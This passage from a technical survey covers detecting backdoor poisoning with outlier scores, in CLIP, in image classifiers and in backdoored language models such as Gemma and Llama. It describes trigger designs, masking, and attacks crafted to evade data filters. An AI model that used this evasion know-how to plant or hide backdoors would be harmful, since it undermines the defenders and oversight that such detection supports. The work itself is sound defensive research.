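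For CLIP, Huang and colleagues suggest computing the scores with ResNet-50 even if the defender plans to deploy another network. This worked in their experiments because ResNet-50 learned every attack, with success rates of at least 67%. It would be a poor choice against a trigger that a vision transformer learns and ResNet-50 doesn't.

### One layer or all of them

Most detectors use the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues, who developed activation clustering, found that detection on handwritten digits improved when they used only that layer. Their result may depend on the kind of attack. When every poisoned sample has the same target label, the network can classify them by the trigger alone, and the poisoned samples cluster in the layers near the output.

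Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, studied attacks that don't give every poisoned sample the same label. In an all-to-all attack, for example, a poisoned image from class 3 is labelled class 4, one from class 4 is labelled class 5, and so on. The network still has to recognise the object, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the output. Hou, Luo and colleagues found that the layer where poisoned and clean samples separated varied with the attack. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) reports that the separation tends to peak at one critical layer, which need not be the last. Its method uses clean samples to locate that layer, and a defender may not have any.

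FLARE avoids choosing a layer by using all hidden layers. It puts their outputs on a common scale and takes one unusually large or small value from each feature map, the grid of responses from one filter. It then drops some of the last layers if they mainly encode the class, splits the dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned. This needs no clean samples, and Hou and colleagues tested it on 22 attacks. However, a cluster's greater stability doesn't prove that it contains poison. Chen and colleagues pointed out a similar problem with their own method, which splits each class in two whether or not it contains poison.

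Joining all the layers into one long vector could weaken a distance-based score. Suppose two clean samples are typically 5 units apart in each of ten layers, and a trigger adds a perpendicular shift of 5 units in one of them. In that layer alone, a poisoned sample is √50 units from a clean one, 41% farther than clean samples are from each other. Across all ten layers, the distance is √275 compared with √250, only 5% farther. A defender could instead score each layer separately and take each sample's highest rank. That would preserve a strong signal in one layer, but it would also give clean samples ten chances to look unusual.

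### Which samples to compare with

Comparing a sample only with others of the same class works less well when classes differ greatly in size. Lin and colleagues tested this by shrinking nine of the ten classes in several datasets, then adding a trigger to images from the small classes and relabelling them as the large class.

With the same number of poisoned samples, the attack became more successful as the imbalance grew, probably because the classifier already favoured the large class. The poison also became harder to detect. On handwritten digits, activation clustering caught 61.8% of it when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 31.5% at 100 times and 0.1% at 200 times. On CIFAR-10, the share that spectral signatures caught fell from 55.6% at a ratio of 2 to 29.7% at a ratio of 100. A handful of poisoned samples in a very large class has little effect on that class's clusters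 or main direction of variation. Lin and colleagues somewhat disadvantaged both methods by using the methods' recommended settings without adjusting them for imbalance.

Lin and colleagues did not test density ratios or isolation forests, but neighbour-based scores have a related problem with small classes. If the largest class in CIFAR-10 keeps its 5,000 images, an imbalance ratio of 200 leaves 25 in each of the others. If the defender scores each class separately, 20 neighbours would be nearly all of a small class, so the score would no longer be local. If the defender instead pools all the classes and draws random batches of 2,048, a batch contains about ten images from each small class. With k = 16, some neighbours of an image from a small class must then come from other classes, so a clean image can look isolated because its class is rare.

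Image-caption data have no classes, so a defender has to pool all the samples. Huang and colleagues also included the caption vectors from each batch in the reference set, since CLIP puts images and captions in the same space. A program that searches for neighbours only among images could give different scores, even with the same network and k.

### Choosing k and the number of trees

Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, cite a finding that changing only k can make LOF's performance vary up to tenfold on some datasets. In the CLIP results, by contrast, k-distance, SLOF and DAO were all stable for k between 16 and 256 in batches of 2,048, though LID was much less stable. In CLIP, k therefore seems to matter less than the choice of network, as long as the poisoning rate is low.

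The number of trees in an isolation forest is easier to choose. Each tree is random, so using four times as many halves the random error in the average path length. A defender can check whether a forest has enough trees by growing two forests from different random seeds and comparing their rankings. If the rankings agree, more trees won't help much, but both forests could still miss the same poison.

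Some researchers have tried to choose both the detector and its settings without labels. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested this on 39 datasets with 297 candidates, including 36 versions of LOF and 81 isolation forests. They compared two kinds of selection method:

- Stand-alone methods judge each candidate by its own output, for example by whether its scores fall into two distinct groups. None was significantly better than choosing a candidate at random.
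- Consensus methods prefer candidates whose rankings agree with those of the others. They beat random choice, but none was significantly better than using an isolation forest with random settings.

Ma and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked samples are true outliers. It averaged 0.342 for a randomly chosen candidate, 0.399 for a randomly chosen isolation forest and 0.404 for the best consensus method. The randomly chosen isolation forest did only about as well as the 84th-best candidate on each dataset. Other kinds of detector did better on 28 of the 39 datasets, but nobody could have identified them without labels.

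Backdoor poison may be especially hard for consensus methods. If masking makes most of the candidates miss the same poisoned group, their results will agree, and the method will reject the few candidates that find it. IREOS, one of the stand-alone methods, can allow for outliers that lie close together, but the user has to supply the size of the group, which is the same unknown that makes k hard to choose. IREOS also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

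Zhao and Akoglu instead learn from older datasets that have labels. Their method, HPOD, records how well many settings worked on those datasets, then uses a new dataset's general statistics and the detector's output to predict which settings will work on it. In their tests, it improved on the default settings by an average of 58% for LOF and 66% for isolation forest, measured by the rank of the chosen setting. A defender could build a similar record by poisoning datasets with known attacks. The predictions would be useful only if the real attack resembled one of those. Also, a few hundred poisoned samples among millions would hardly affect the general statistics that HPOD uses.

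In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) remove the need to choose settings. Their detector, OutFormer, is a neural network trained on artificial datasets with labelled outliers. It takes a new dataset as input and scores samples without further training. On a standard collection of benchmarks, it had the best average rank of 12 methods, though its advantage over a plain nearest-neighbour score was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). However, OutFormer's reference data are meant to contain no outliers, which a defender with only a suspect training set can't guarantee.

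### The assumed share of outliers

Many outlier-detection programs require the user to specify what share of the data is anomalous, often called the contamination. The program then flags that share of the samples, starting with the highest scores. The chosen share doesn't change the ranking, so it has no effect on the AUC, but it determines how much data the defender loses. Olteanu and colleagues argue that turning scores into decisions is part of fitting a model, and found that most surveys of outlier detection leave this step out.

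Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, say there were no good methods for estimating the share of anomalies in a dataset. They propose combining the scores of several detectors to estimate a probability distribution for this share. On 22 datasets, using the distribution's mean to set the cut-off worked better than several alternatives.

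For a defender, though, the share of anomalies isn't the poisoning rate. A web dataset contains broken images, odd crops and rare subjects, which can easily outnumber the poison. If 3% of the images are unusual and 0.01% are poisoned, even a perfect estimate of the contamination is 300 times the poisoning rate. A cut-off based on that estimate could still miss the poison if many harmless oddities rank above it.

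Copying a cut-off from another dataset is also risky. Lin and colleagues use a noise-based score in which low values are suspicious. The right cut-off was about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. Using 0.5 on the imbalanced data would have flagged a large share of the clean images. Lin and colleagues set the cut-off from a small clean sample each time, which a defender without data known to be clean can't do.

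TraceGuard, a filter developed by Li and colleagues, ranks the data in five ways, counts how many rankings put each sample near the top, and sets its cut-off at a point in the list where those counts drop. A defender could try the same with k-distance, SLOF and isolation forest, but the first two use the same neighbour distances and would often agree for that reason alone. Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard removed data unnecessarily when there was no poison, so the approach doesn't reliably recognise a clean dataset.

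### Why a high AUC can mean few true hits

The share of flagged samples that are really poisoned depends on the poisoning rate π as well as on the detector:

share of flags that are right = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

SLOF had an AUC of 99.86% against the patch on ResNet-50, and an FPR of 0.25% at 95% TPR. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs were poisoned. A threshold with 95% TPR flags about 219 of them and about 5,750 clean pairs, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned.

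The table applies the same calculation to other attacks that Huang and colleagues tested. The threshold always catches 95% of the poison.

| Network and attack | Score | Poisoned pairs | FPR at 95% TPR | Clean pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | SLOF | 230 | 0.25% | 5,750 | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, blended pattern | SLOF | 2,300 | 0.03% | 690 | 76% |
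| ResNet-50, clean-label | SLOF | 1,610 | 11.23% | 258,000 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50, several triggers and targets | SLOF | 2,300 | 4.36% | 100,000 | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16, patch | SLOF | 2,300 | 22.91% | 527,000 | 0.4% |
| ViT-B/16, patch | k-distance | 2,300 | 6.23% | 143,000 | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/16, blended pattern | SLOF | 2,300 | 62.72% | 1,443,000 | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/16, blended pattern | k-distance | 2,300 | 0.07% | 1,610 | 58% |

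A high AUC can be misleading. For the clean-label attack on ResNet-50, SLOF had an AUC of 97.10%, but a defender would have to discard more than a tenth of the dataset to catch 95% of the poison. The AUC averages over all the poisoned samples, while the amount a defender has to discard depends on the few that are hardest to detect.

Huang and colleagues prefer the AUC because a defender without labels can't set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of the poison, but such a defender can't calculate the AUC either. The FPR is more useful for deciding whether to use the method, because it measures the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

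In most of these cases, inspecting the flagged pairs by hand would take a long time and turn up few poisoned ones. At ten seconds each, the 5,969 flags for the patch would take about 17 hours, and a reviewer would see roughly 26 harmless pairs for every poisoned one. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger could also easily overlook faint stripes or slight warping, which are harder to see than a small patch. Discarding all pairs above the cut-off makes more sense, provided that the model can be trained adequately without them.

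### Removing a tenth of the data and retraining

Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and training a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes, without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
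| Patch | 100% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Blended pattern | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Faint stripes | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Several triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Several triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
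| One image, many captions | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

Losing data alone can't explain these drops. Removing 10% of the pairs at random would leave about 207 of the 230 poisoned pairs in the patch attack, and probably most of the backdoor.

The number of poisoned pairs left explains only part of the difference between attacks. The FPR figures for DAO imply that at most 12 survived in the patch attack and at most 115 in the attack with several triggers and targets, where 15.0% of attempts still succeeded. But at least 80 must have survived in the clean-label attack, which failed completely. Clean-label attacks probably need more poisoned pairs to work, because the model can learn the correct caption from the rest of the picture. That would help the defender, since clean-label poison was also the hardest to find on ResNet-50.

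Removing only 1% of the data, or 23,000 pairs, was enough to stop the patch attack. Huang and colleagues report that 5% is enough for the other kinds of trigger, but this seems too optimistic for the photo filter and for attacks that use several triggers with several targets, which still succeeded some of the time after a 10% cut. A defender doesn't know which attack they face, so 10% is the safer choice if they can spare that much data.

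Huang and colleagues eliminated most of the remaining attack success by adding a retraining objective that compares images with similar images. No attack then succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and ImageNet accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%. SafeCLIP and RoCLIP, two training methods designed to resist poison, were less reliable on the unfiltered data. With either method, the attack with one image and many captions still succeeded 100% of the time, and the blended-pattern attack succeeded over 50% of the time.

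Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' features for seven datasets. For most attacks, filtering lowered average accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. For the attack that used several triggers with one target, average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on photographs of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. Each figure seems to come from one retrained model, so these larger drops could be due to chance, or the filter may have removed useful pictures.

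### Placeholders and a birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also scored CC3M without adding any poison and looked through the highest-ranked images. Some were placeholders with the message "this image is no longer available", paired with captions that still described the missing originals. These pairs could only teach the model false associations, so removing them does no harm.

They suggest that such images explain why filtering did so little harm. This is plausible, but they don't say how many of these images there were, and a model trained on 2.3 million pairs might also lose little if the missing 10% were random. Retraining after removing a random 10% would show whether the pairs with high scores were less valuable than average.

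The 798 birthday-cake pictures also ranked high, and Huang and colleagues suspected that these had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern that would move any image's vector towards their shared caption while covering as little of the image as possible. On ImageNet test images, the pattern they recovered from their own model worked 92.4% of the time, and the one from the public model trained on CC12M worked even more often.

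A search like this can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so they ran it twice more with a caption about a great white shark. Those patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The difference from the cake search supports the idea of an accidental backdoor, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the shark searches started from random pixels and the cake search from an image of a real cake.

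The cake pictures count as clean in the FPR figures. If all 798 scored above the threshold for the patch attack, they would make up 14% of the 5,750 false alarms. A defender would be right to remove most of them, even though no attacker put them there. Someone who found the pattern could use it against any model trained on the same pictures.

### The cost to rare subjects

Other false alarms are likely to be good pictures of rare subjects. Li and colleagues note that such harmless examples can get extreme scores, and random batches can make even 200 photographs of the same rare bird look isolated. If all 200 rank in the top 10%, the filter removes them all, whereas removing 10% of the data at random would take about 20 of them.

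This would barely show in average accuracy. ImageNet has 1,000 equally weighted classes, so a model that could no longer recognise one of them would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. A model with 17% accuracy also recognises few rare subjects to begin with. The small losses that Huang and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of how well a larger model would learn rare subjects from filtered data.

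Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender could keep the flagged pairs for a form of training that is less vulnerable to poison, instead of discarding them. This can reintroduce the backdoor, as happened with the faint stripes when Dolatabadi and colleagues returned suspicious images to training without their labels.

An easier precaution is to compare the filter's removal rates for different caption words. If it removes 10% of the dataset but 80% of the pairs that mention a particular bird, the defender can look at those pictures and restore them if they are genuine. The inspection matters because a high removal rate for one word could also mean that the filter has found the attacker's target.

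## Detection with a trusted clean reference set

A defender who has some samples known to be clean can look for each sample's neighbours among those alone. Poisoned samples then can't mask one another, however many there are, because none of them is in the reference set. In the earlier example, clean samples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and poisoned ones at 10, 10.1 and 10.2. With k = 2 and all eight samples as the reference set, no poisoned sample has a SLOF above 1.5. With only the five clean samples as the reference set, the poisoned ones score 5.25, 5.33 and 5.40, while no clean sample scores above 2.

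Detection now means checking whether a sample fits a known distribution, so gaps in the clean set become the main weakness. If the training set also contains a harmless group from 20 to 24 and the defender has no clean samples from that group, a sample at 20 has a SLOF of 12.75, more than twice the score of any poisoned sample. Clean references also don't help detect a poisoned sample in the middle of a clean cluster, because that sample still looks normal.

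### Screening a training set or checking inputs

Most research that uses clean reference sets checks inputs to a deployed model rather than screening a training set. The defender may have bought the model without seeing its training data, and the attacker may have trained it. Inputs arrive one at a time, and a false alarm rejects a legitimate request, whereas a false alarm in training-set screening only discards one sample among many.

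Checking inputs to a trained model can also be easier than checking its training samples. An attacker has no reason to put a trigger on an input that the model would already assign to the target class, so a triggered input usually shows something other than the class the model predicts. This is true even if the attacker planted the backdoor with clean-label poison. The clean-label samples in the training set have no such mismatch, so good results on inputs may overstate how well a method would find those samples.

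Some detectors designed to screen a model's inputs can also find poisoned training samples. *IBD-PSC* (2024) trains a model on the poisoned training set, then applies its input detector to that set. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught all the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms.

### LOF with a replacement classifier

Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and gets back one with a backdoor. The user has a clean validation set but doesn't know the trigger or the target. Their defence treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier, and makes two checks on each input:

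- LOF checks whether the features look normal. It doesn't use the full feature vector, only three measures of its size: the sum of the absolute values, the ordinary length and the largest absolute value. Each class has its own LOF detector, fitted to clean samples, and an input fails only if every detector finds it unusual.
- A replacement classifier checks the step from features to output. The user trains this small network on the clean samples' features and labels. An input fails if the replacement and the original classifier predict different classes.

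The defence flags an input that fails either check. The table shows the share of poisoned inputs the defence missed in six of the eleven main tests.

| Dataset and trigger | Missed by LOF | Missed by replacement classifier | Missed by both | Clean inputs flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixel pattern | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Traffic signs, white box | 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
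| Traffic signs, moving square | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 98.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, box and circle | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.6% |

LOF alone missed over 94% of the poisoned inputs in seven of the eleven tests and under 1% in three. Part of the problem may be the cut-off, which was so strict that LOF never flagged more than 0.5% of clean inputs. Fu and colleagues don't report an AUC, which would show whether a looser cut-off would have helped.

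The three measures of size also discard a lot of information. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have the same sum, length and largest value but point in different directions. LOF would therefore miss a trigger that changes only the direction of the features. These results are weak evidence about how LOF would perform on complete feature vectors.

The two checks complemented each other on CIFAR-10 and the faces, possibly because the box and circle produced features that pointed in the target class's usual direction but had an unusual size. The replacement classifier would then make the same prediction as the original, while LOF would detect the unusual size. The photo filter evaded both checks. Adding random noise to the clean samples and refitting both checks reduced the filter's attack success rate from 69.6% to 7.75%.

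### LID against the predicted class

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts four detectors of adversarial examples to detect backdoors. One of them estimates an input's LID from its distances to clean samples of the class the model predicts. If a trigger makes the model classify a 7 as a 1, the detector compares the image with clean images of 1s.

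Another detector uses kernel density, also within the predicted class:

density(x) = mean of exp(−d(x, xᵢ)² / σ²) over the clean samples xᵢ of that class

where d is the distance between features in the last hidden layer and σ sets how quickly a sample's contribution falls with distance. A low density is suspicious. A third method uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the label at each layer, then looks for unusual changes of label from one layer to the next. The table gives the AUCs of these three methods on backdoored inputs.

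| Dataset and trigger | LID | Kernel density | Label changes between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 96.7% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 99.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Faces, square | 87.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Faces, watermark | 75.9% | 70.9% | 95.7% |

Kernel density beat LID clearly on the face square and slightly on MNIST, tied with it on traffic signs and lost to it on the watermark. With clean references, distance alone may be enough to reveal the trigger, and kernel density responds to overall distance, which LID ignores.

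The face experiments also had little clean data, with only 1,000 clean images of 83 people. Jin and colleagues used only 10 neighbours, so the random error in an LID estimate would be about a third of its value. They attribute the poor watermark results to a trigger that spreads across the whole picture. However, the label-change method still detected this trigger well, so the network did process those images differently. Jin and colleagues chose k and σ by trying different values, so the results for LID and kernel density may be somewhat optimistic.

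The MNIST attack poisoned 10% of the training images (6,000 of 60,000). In CLIP, LID had already reversed at a poisoning rate of 1%, when poisoned images filled one another's neighbourhoods. In the MNIST test, poisoned inputs still had high LID when all the neighbours were clean. The masking explanation predicts this result, but the networks and data differ too much for the comparison to prove that clean references prevent the reversal.

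### Activations of language models

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, can serve as deep features for text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The second set of names works much like a trigger. The detectors had to recognise prompts with the second set after seeing only trusted prompts with the first.

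LOF averaged an AUC of 84.6% on Mistral 7B and 76.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction, averaged 81.6% and 74.1%. The two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so combining them would probably add little.

These averages cover tasks with very different results. On Llama, the average over all detectors was 93% for addition but 53% for judging sentiment and 49% for comparing city populations. Llama had learned the faulty rule in all three cases, so the low scores weren't simply due to a failed attack.

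The trusted prompts also differed from the test prompts in ways unrelated to the faulty rule. They contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the normal names, while the test used the hardest quarter and twelve other names. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". The average AUC on that set was 52% for Mistral. A detector that relies on such a reference set can wrongly flag a hard question as an anomaly, though the experiment doesn't separate this effect from others.

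In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested detection on actual backdoors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on data in which a fifth of the samples were poisoned, then checked prompts against 4,409 clean ones. With a fixed string as the trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 77.9% after the model had seen 1,024 fine-tuning samples and 94.3% after 4,096. Detection improved as the model learned the backdoor, as it did with the noise-based score on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, the AUC was only 55.4%, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A method that ranks neighbours across layers reached 76.1%.

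Their own method reached 98.2% on the same trigger. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each prompt changes. Losses should change similarly for prompts that rely on the same internal processing, so a prompt is suspicious if its loss doesn't rise and fall with those of trusted prompts. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with a tenth of a second for the distance-based methods.

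A clean set can also be used to train a reference model instead of supplying neighbours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains one on trigger-free prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Large differences between the two models' activations on a new prompt then suggest hidden behaviour that the reference model could not learn from its training prompts.

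Screening the fine-tuning data looks harder. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and ran three text anomaly detectors without a clean reference set. Most configurations found no poison. The best found 39% of it, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poison made the model leak other contributors' data rather than planting a backdoor. The detectors also analysed the text without the poisoned model's activations, so they couldn't use anything the model had learned.

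*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) checks the fine-tuned model as a whole for shifts in its hidden states. The method reached an AUC of 100% with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. It can warn a defender of poisoning but doesn't identify the samples to remove.

### SCR: subtracting normal variation

SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, screens training sets. It assumes that clean samples of a class vary in many harmless ways, while samples with the same trigger deviate in a shared direction. Using 30 clean samples per class, it works as follows:

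1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record the features of every sample.
2. Rebuild each sample's features h from the features hⱼ of clean samples in its class. The weights αⱼ can't be negative, must add up to 1, and minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ². The λ term discourages relying on only a few clean samples.
3. Subtract the rebuilt features from the originals.
4. In each class, look for a group of samples whose remainders are shifted in the same direction. Continue only with classes where this shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes.
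5. In those classes, flag samples whose remainders extend unusually far in the shared direction. The cut-off comes from applying the same procedure to the clean samples, leaving each one out of its own reconstruction.

Suppose two clean samples have features (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two poisoned samples have features (1, 2) and (3, 2). If we ignore the λ term, the weighted averages of the clean samples closest to the poisoned samples are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Subtracting these averages leaves (0, 2) for both poisoned samples, which removes the harmless difference between the two and keeps only the shift they share.

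Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The average true positive rate was at least 99.7% on each dataset, and the false positive rates were 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. SCR removed nothing from the three datasets when they contained no poison. However, the main comparison included only attacks with a success rate above 80%, so it doesn't show how SCR handles weak attacks like the clean-label one on CLIP's vision transformer.

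The low false positive rates also depend on checking few classes. When SCR checked every class instead of only the suspicious ones, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. With only the suspicious classes checked, the 1.96% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 amounts to roughly 950 clean images. If they all came from the target class, SCR removed nearly a fifth of that class's clean images. This seems to have done little harm, because accuracy on the target class after retraining was 93.0%, about the same as with a network trained on the original clean data.

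Choosing suspicious classes in this way assumes that the attack has a single target. In an all-to-all attack, every class could contain a shift, so none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with multiple targets to future work.

The method of reconstruction matters too. With the nearest clean sample in place of the weighted average, SCR caught 18% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on the other datasets. The difference between two individual images is probably mostly harmless variation, which hides the shift. With a plain average of the five nearest clean samples, SCR caught 66% to 88%. A small clean set can therefore be much more useful for modelling normal variation than for supplying individual neighbours.

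### How much clean data is enough?

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that published defences assume between 100 verified samples and 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. The methods in this section also vary widely in what they require.

| Method and test | Clean samples | Clean samples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 |
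| Fu and colleagues, faces | 11,547 | 9 |
| Jin and colleagues, faces | 1,000 | About 12 |
| Keenan and colleagues, language models | 4,409 | No classes |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 30 |
| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 30 |

A requirement that looks small per class becomes large when there are many classes, as with DIFT's clean anchors.

When Fu and colleagues halved the clean set, the attack success rate stayed near zero for the moving square on traffic signs but rose from 0.1% to 37.6% for the box and circle on CIFAR-10. Both checks had caught the moving square, but only LOF had caught the box and circle, so the loss of data probably weakened LOF more than the other check. SCR's detection rate improved little beyond about 30 clean samples per class.

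Keenan and colleagues reached an AUC of 98.8% on CIFAR-10 with only 50 trusted images for comparison, but their experiments also used 2,500 other clean images to guide the changes to the network's weights.

Han and colleagues found that the spread of clean samples across classes mattered more than their number. A few verified poisoned samples also helped their method substantially, because they show directly where the attack is, which clean samples can do only by elimination. A defender who inspects samples carefully enough to certify some as clean may also find poisoned ones.

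### Contaminated references

A reference set is useful only if it is actually clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images and uses 100 reference samples. It caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. The detector doesn't use neighbours, so this result doesn't carry over directly to LOF or LID.

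The effect of a poisoned reference sample on a neighbour-based score depends on the score and on k. With k = 2 and clean reference samples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding a poisoned one at 10.1 lowers the SLOF of a poisoned sample at 10 from 5.25 to 1.92, just below the highest clean score. Its k-distance falls only from 7 to 6, which is still three times the highest clean value. With k = 16, one poisoned reference sample would affect SLOF much less, but it could still greatly reduce LID, as a single close neighbour did in the earlier calculation.

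A larger reference set isn't necessarily safer, because at the same contamination rate it contains more poisoned samples, which can cause masking again, as in larger batches.

Keenan and colleagues tested how poison in the trusted set affects detection on CIFAR-10. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUC fell from 98.4% to 93.1% for one version of their method and from 99.7% to 87.8% for another. The same amount of poison with a different trigger had almost no effect. Their method averages over many trusted samples, which limits the influence of each one.

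Checking reference samples by eye isn't reliable. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, people were good at spotting poisoned samples with wrong labels but did little better than chance when only the image had changed. Several automated methods for selecting clean samples did worse than random selection against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues proposed META-SIFT, which searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks.

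At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample may be good enough, because 1,000 samples will usually all be clean. At 1%, 100 samples will all be clean only 37% of the time. Sampling each class separately is riskier because the poison can be concentrated in one class. If 10% of the target class is poisoned, 30 random samples from it will all be clean only 4% of the time.

Some methods for image-caption models use no clean images. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a test image with paraphrases of the caption that the model predicts. A clean image should match the paraphrases too, while a triggered image matches the attacker's caption but lies far from its paraphrases.

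*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses the most suspicious image-caption pairs as references instead of a clean set. Its first stage selected 100 pairs, of which 92% to 98% were poisoned, depending on the attack. The AUC stayed above 87% even when 80% of the references were harmless.

### References from another source

Clean data from a different source can make ordinary training samples look anomalous. For example, a company might use carefully checked product photographs to screen pictures from the web. Keenan and colleagues simulated a milder mismatch by adding random noise to their trusted images. Moderate noise did little harm, but with stronger noise the AUC of one version of their method fell from 99.7% to 71.7%, while another's stayed at 98.5%.

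A defender can test for such a mismatch without knowing which samples are poisoned. They can set aside part of the clean set, score it against the rest, and compare its median score with that of the training data. A few poisoned samples barely change the median of a large dataset. If the training data's median is much higher, the likely cause is a difference between the sources, and a cut-off based on the clean set would flag far too many samples.

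## Attacks designed to blend in with clean samples

A clean reference set prevents masking, but it doesn't help detect a poisoned sample whose features resemble those of clean samples. An attacker who expects the defender to use an outlier score can try to make such samples.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poison without assumptions is ill-defined, so every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Many assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form separate groups in the features of a network trained on both.

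If poisoned and clean samples had identically distributed features, no score computed from those features, including LOF, isolation forest and LID, could do better than chance. But even a poisoned group that is far from all the clean samples can be hidden from a density ratio such as SLOF by masking. An attacker can therefore evade SLOF either by moving poison in among the clean samples or by crowding it together. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists crowding and optimising the poison to evade detection as ways to defeat filters that rely on poison being far from clean data.

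### Poison that passes five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, each of which removed the most anomalous 5% of each class. One filter used k-distance with k = 5. The others measured distance from the class average, position along the line between the two class averages, training loss, and distance from the main directions of variation.

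Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five data filters the defender used. Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks that were not designed to evade filters, and none of them got past the filters.

The k-distance filter failed because of masking. Three percent of the 4,137 training emails is about 124 poisoned ones, far more than the five needed to fill a neighbourhood, so they could easily be one another's nearest neighbours. Koh and colleagues found that the filter did not make their first attack any less effective. They also proved that, for two-class linear classifiers such as logistic regression and under certain conditions, crowding the poisoned samples together doesn't increase the number an attacker needs.

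These results apply directly to k-distance, but they don't show how LOF, isolation forest or LID would have performed. The attacks also aimed to lower a linear classifier's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. On one dataset, the samples were feature vectors from a neural network, and the attacker could set them to any values. A real attacker can only change the image and can't be sure the network will turn it into the intended features.

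Even with this well-informed attacker, the first attack barely changed the test error on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class averages limit the damage on that dataset when used together.

### Weakening the separation in deep features

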